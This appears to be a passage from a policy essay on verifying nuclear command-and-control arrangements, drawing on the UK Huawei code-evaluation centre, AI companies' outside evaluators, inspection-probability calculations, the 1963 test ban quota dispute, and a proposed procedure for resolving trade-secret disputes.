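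A parliamentary committee objected in 2013 that the "self-policing arrangement" was unlikely to provide enough assurance. It wanted the staff to work for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, as Information Age's *MPs unconvinced by Huawei’s cyber security unit, “the Cell”* reported. But the national security adviser, Kim Darroch, considered having Huawei employ them the best way to keep full access to its products, code and engineers, according to the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013). Huawei had confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would have made it harder to show the code to outsiders.

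Darroch did recommend closer supervision. From 2014 an oversight board met every quarter under the head of the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), with a Huawei executive as deputy chair. Each year security-cleared auditors from Ernst & Young checked whether the centre's budget, hiring, purchasing and reporting were independent of Huawei's headquarters. They did not judge the centre's technical work. One of their findings for 2020 was that Huawei had been late on six of nine hardware requests, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021). The board decided that the delays had not harmed the centre's work.

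The staff read Huawei's source code in a building that both the government and Huawei had approved as secure. In 2018 they finished 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to the networks. The NCSC blamed poor engineering, not interference by the Chinese state. The board agreed unanimously on a report that described "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's work, so the Huawei executive on the board must have accepted it. People on a company's payroll can evidently produce findings that hurt the company, at least when someone else vets and supervises them.

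For years, however, the centre could not show that the code it read was the code running in British networks. To do so, its staff had to build each product from the source code themselves and compare the result with what Huawei had shipped. In 2019 the HCSEC Oversight Board described why this failed:

- The computers on which Huawei built its software still contained leftovers from earlier builds.
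- Some of its tools could turn the same source code into different programs.
- Components that appeared to be the same version differed significantly.
- Huawei did manage a repeatable build of one product, but no British network could install that version, because it depended on other versions that the networks did not have.

By the end of 2020, ten years after the centre opened, Huawei had supplied eight builds that staff could link to its products. It promised to do the same for all officially released versions of the network products it sold in Britain from then on.

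Verifying claim (d), that the installed software is the declared software, took a decade even with a company that wanted to keep its customers. A nuclear-armed state would find this easier for its order system, which is a much smaller program, but only if it set up a clean, repeatable build process before inspections began.

The centre was more vulnerable to politics than to Huawei's managers. American sanctions on Huawei from 2019 also affected the centre, and Huawei moved it into a separate company to keep it running. In July 2020 the British government decided to remove Huawei from its 5G networks by 2027, after the NCSC warned that the sanctions would make some products too hard to check. The centre's annual reports stopped appearing after 2021, according to City A.M.'s *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*. TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei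 oversight committee despite continued presence* reports that the government has since ended the oversight committee.

Huawei paid the staff of the centre that inspected its equipment in Britain, but the centre worked partly because the British government vetted them and could tell the country's networks to stop buying from Huawei. In a nuclear command post, the host would both pay and vet the inspectors, and its rival would have no purchases to withhold. The rival could still take over part of Britain's role by rejecting names from a list of candidates, commissioning the yearly audit and sitting on the board.

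### Could the AI companies' auditors do it?

Leading AI companies began to admit outsiders on similar terms in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that in October the company started giving employee-level access to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk teams, but may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can insist on narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the redacted material.

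Other evaluators work under more restrictive terms. SecureBio, which reviews biological and chemical risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

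All of this is voluntary, including the September White House accord in which the companies promised to use outside auditors. The companies choose their evaluators and can change the terms. As Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out, Anthropic will also pay for an evaluation by Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already runs a joint business group.

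The arrangements are also domestic. Beijing has no reason to trust American evaluators chosen by an American company, and Washington would not trust Chinese ones either. They also address a different question, since METR studies how risky a model is and how its maker behaves, not what an army has connected the model to. If "customer data" includes the armed forces' data, METR cannot see it.

They could still provide trained people and tested rules for handling secrets. In the example system, evaluators could test the language model before delivery and sign the hash of the version they tested. Inspectors could then check that the command post runs that version. If the military had retrained the model, someone with a clearance would have to repeat the tests. None of this would help with the order system, which contains no AI.

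### How many inspections are enough?

Britain wanted the Huawei centre to examine every relevant product at least once every two years. That is too slow for a language model that gets several new versions a year. The example system has only one order computer, so inspectors could come whenever the host changes the computer's program. There are more launchers, so a treaty would probably set a yearly quota for visits to them.

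Let N be the number of sites, k the number that the host has secretly altered, and n the number that inspectors visit at random. The chance of visiting at least one altered site is

**P = 1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)**

Suppose the fictional state has 50 silos and has altered five of them to fire without an order. If inspectors check three silos at random, the chance that they miss all five altered ones is 45/50 × 44/49 × 43/48, or about 72%, so the chance of finding at least one is 28%. Checking seven silos raises that chance to 55%.

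The formula assumes that inspectors recognise every altered site they visit. The Huawei centre's experience suggests that this is optimistic for software. The last column of the table assumes that inspectors recognise only half of the altered silos they visit.

| Inspections | 5 of 50 altered | 1 of 50 altered | 5 of 50 altered, half recognisable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28% | 6% | 14% |
| 7 | 55% | 14% | 31% |
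| 22 | 95% | 44% | 72% |

The host must also have too little time to restore a silo between learning of a visit and the inspectors' arrival. If five silos stay altered and inspectors recognise every altered silo they visit, the chance of finding at least one within three years is 62% with three inspections a year and 91% with seven.

More visits also expose more secrets. In the invented figures for the trade-off between secrecy and detection, a deal on the order system needed a detection chance between 70% and 75%. If the same range applied to five altered silos out of 50, the quota would have to be eleven inspections, because ten give a 69% chance and twelve give 76%.

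### Three or seven in 1963

American and Soviet negotiators argued over similar numbers during the nuclear test ban talks. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to visit the sites of some unexplained tremors. Its standard figure in the early 1960s was 20 visits a year, meant to sample 20% of the unidentified events on Soviet territory (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). That implies about 100 such events a year.

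If five of those 100 tremors had been secret tests and inspectors had chosen which to visit at random, 20 visits would have had a 68% chance of reaching at least one test. Seven visits would have had a 31% chance, and three a 14% chance. Real inspectors would have done better by going to the most suspicious tremors first.

The Americans lowered their demand to eight to ten inspections, and early in 1963 to seven, as The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported that March. The Soviet Union offered two or three. Nikita Khrushchev often said that more than three would amount to spying, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official American history. In his memoirs he gave a franker reason, that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

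A misunderstanding made the quarrel worse. The American negotiator Arthur Dean met a Soviet deputy foreign minister twice in the autumn of 1962 without an interpreter, and the Soviet side later claimed that he had offered two to four inspections. His colleague William Foster denied this in Geneva, saying that Dean had mentioned eight to ten and that a Soviet diplomat had checked the figure with Dean's aide after the second meeting (Office of the Historian, *173. Disto 1129 from Geneva, March 11*).

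Dean had attributed the lower demand to progress in American research on detecting tests. The Soviet negotiator Nikolai Fedorenko replied in January 1963 that if the United States could halve its quota, the old number had been baseless (Office of the Historian, *162. Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*). *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes both three and seven as political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept. That seems right for the final figures, although seismology had narrowed the range.

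The two sides disagreed about how to conduct inspections as well as how many to allow. Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five visits if they agreed on the procedures, but they never did. In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three, and the treaty the two sides signed in August did not ban underground tests.

Negotiators on nuclear command could avoid some of this by first agreeing on the number of sites, the smallest violation that worries them and the chance of detection they want. The formula would then give the quota. But choosing the smallest violation is also a political decision. A single silo that fires without an order could start a war, which is a reason to set k = 1. Even inspecting seven of 50 silos would then give only a 14% chance of finding the violation.

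### When the host cites a trade secret

Suppose inspectors tracing the cables of the order system come to a locked cabinet. The host says it contains the language model's server, whose layout is a trade secret of the company that built it. Under managed access, the host may cover the server but must still show whether any cable runs from the cabinet to the order system. If the two sides cannot agree on how to do this, they need a dispute procedure with a definite end.

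The New START commission would be a poor model because it decided by consensus, so a host could block any finding against itself. For an agreement on training large AI models, Daley suggests a rapid challenge process, with consequences that increase in steps, from closer inspection to losing access to the other side's market. He also wants sensitive technical assessments to go to a panel that has security clearances or that both sides trust. For the locked cabinet, a procedure could combine these ideas with METR's rule on redactions. The deadlines and penalties here are invented:

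1. The inspectors seal the cabinet and the cables leading out of it, so that nothing changes during the argument.
2. Within a day, the host states in writing what it is withholding, whose secret it is and which question this leaves open. It does not describe the secret.
3. Within three days, the host offers another way to answer. It could, for example, remove the server under a cover and let inspectors examine the empty cabinet and every cable.
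4. If the inspectors reject the offer, a panel looks inside. It has two cleared specialists from the host country, whom the rival picked from a list, and one expert from a neutral state. They answer the agreed question with yes or no and report nothing else.
5. If the host refuses the panel, or ten days pass without an answer, the inspectors treat the cabinet as connected to the order system. This takes effect without a vote, and the rival gets two extra inspections that year.

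The company could send an observer but could not stop the panel, since the host could otherwise use its supplier's objections to avoid scrutiny. The inspecting state could say publicly that a question remained open, as METR can. To discourage that state from using challenges to look for commercial secrets, each challenge would count as one of its yearly inspections unless the panel found a connection.

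Two extra inspections would not deter a host from hiding an automatic launch system, because it would value the system far more than avoiding the inspections. The fifth step would still prevent the host from prolonging an argument over trade secrets, and its rival would know within ten days that the question had gone unanswered.
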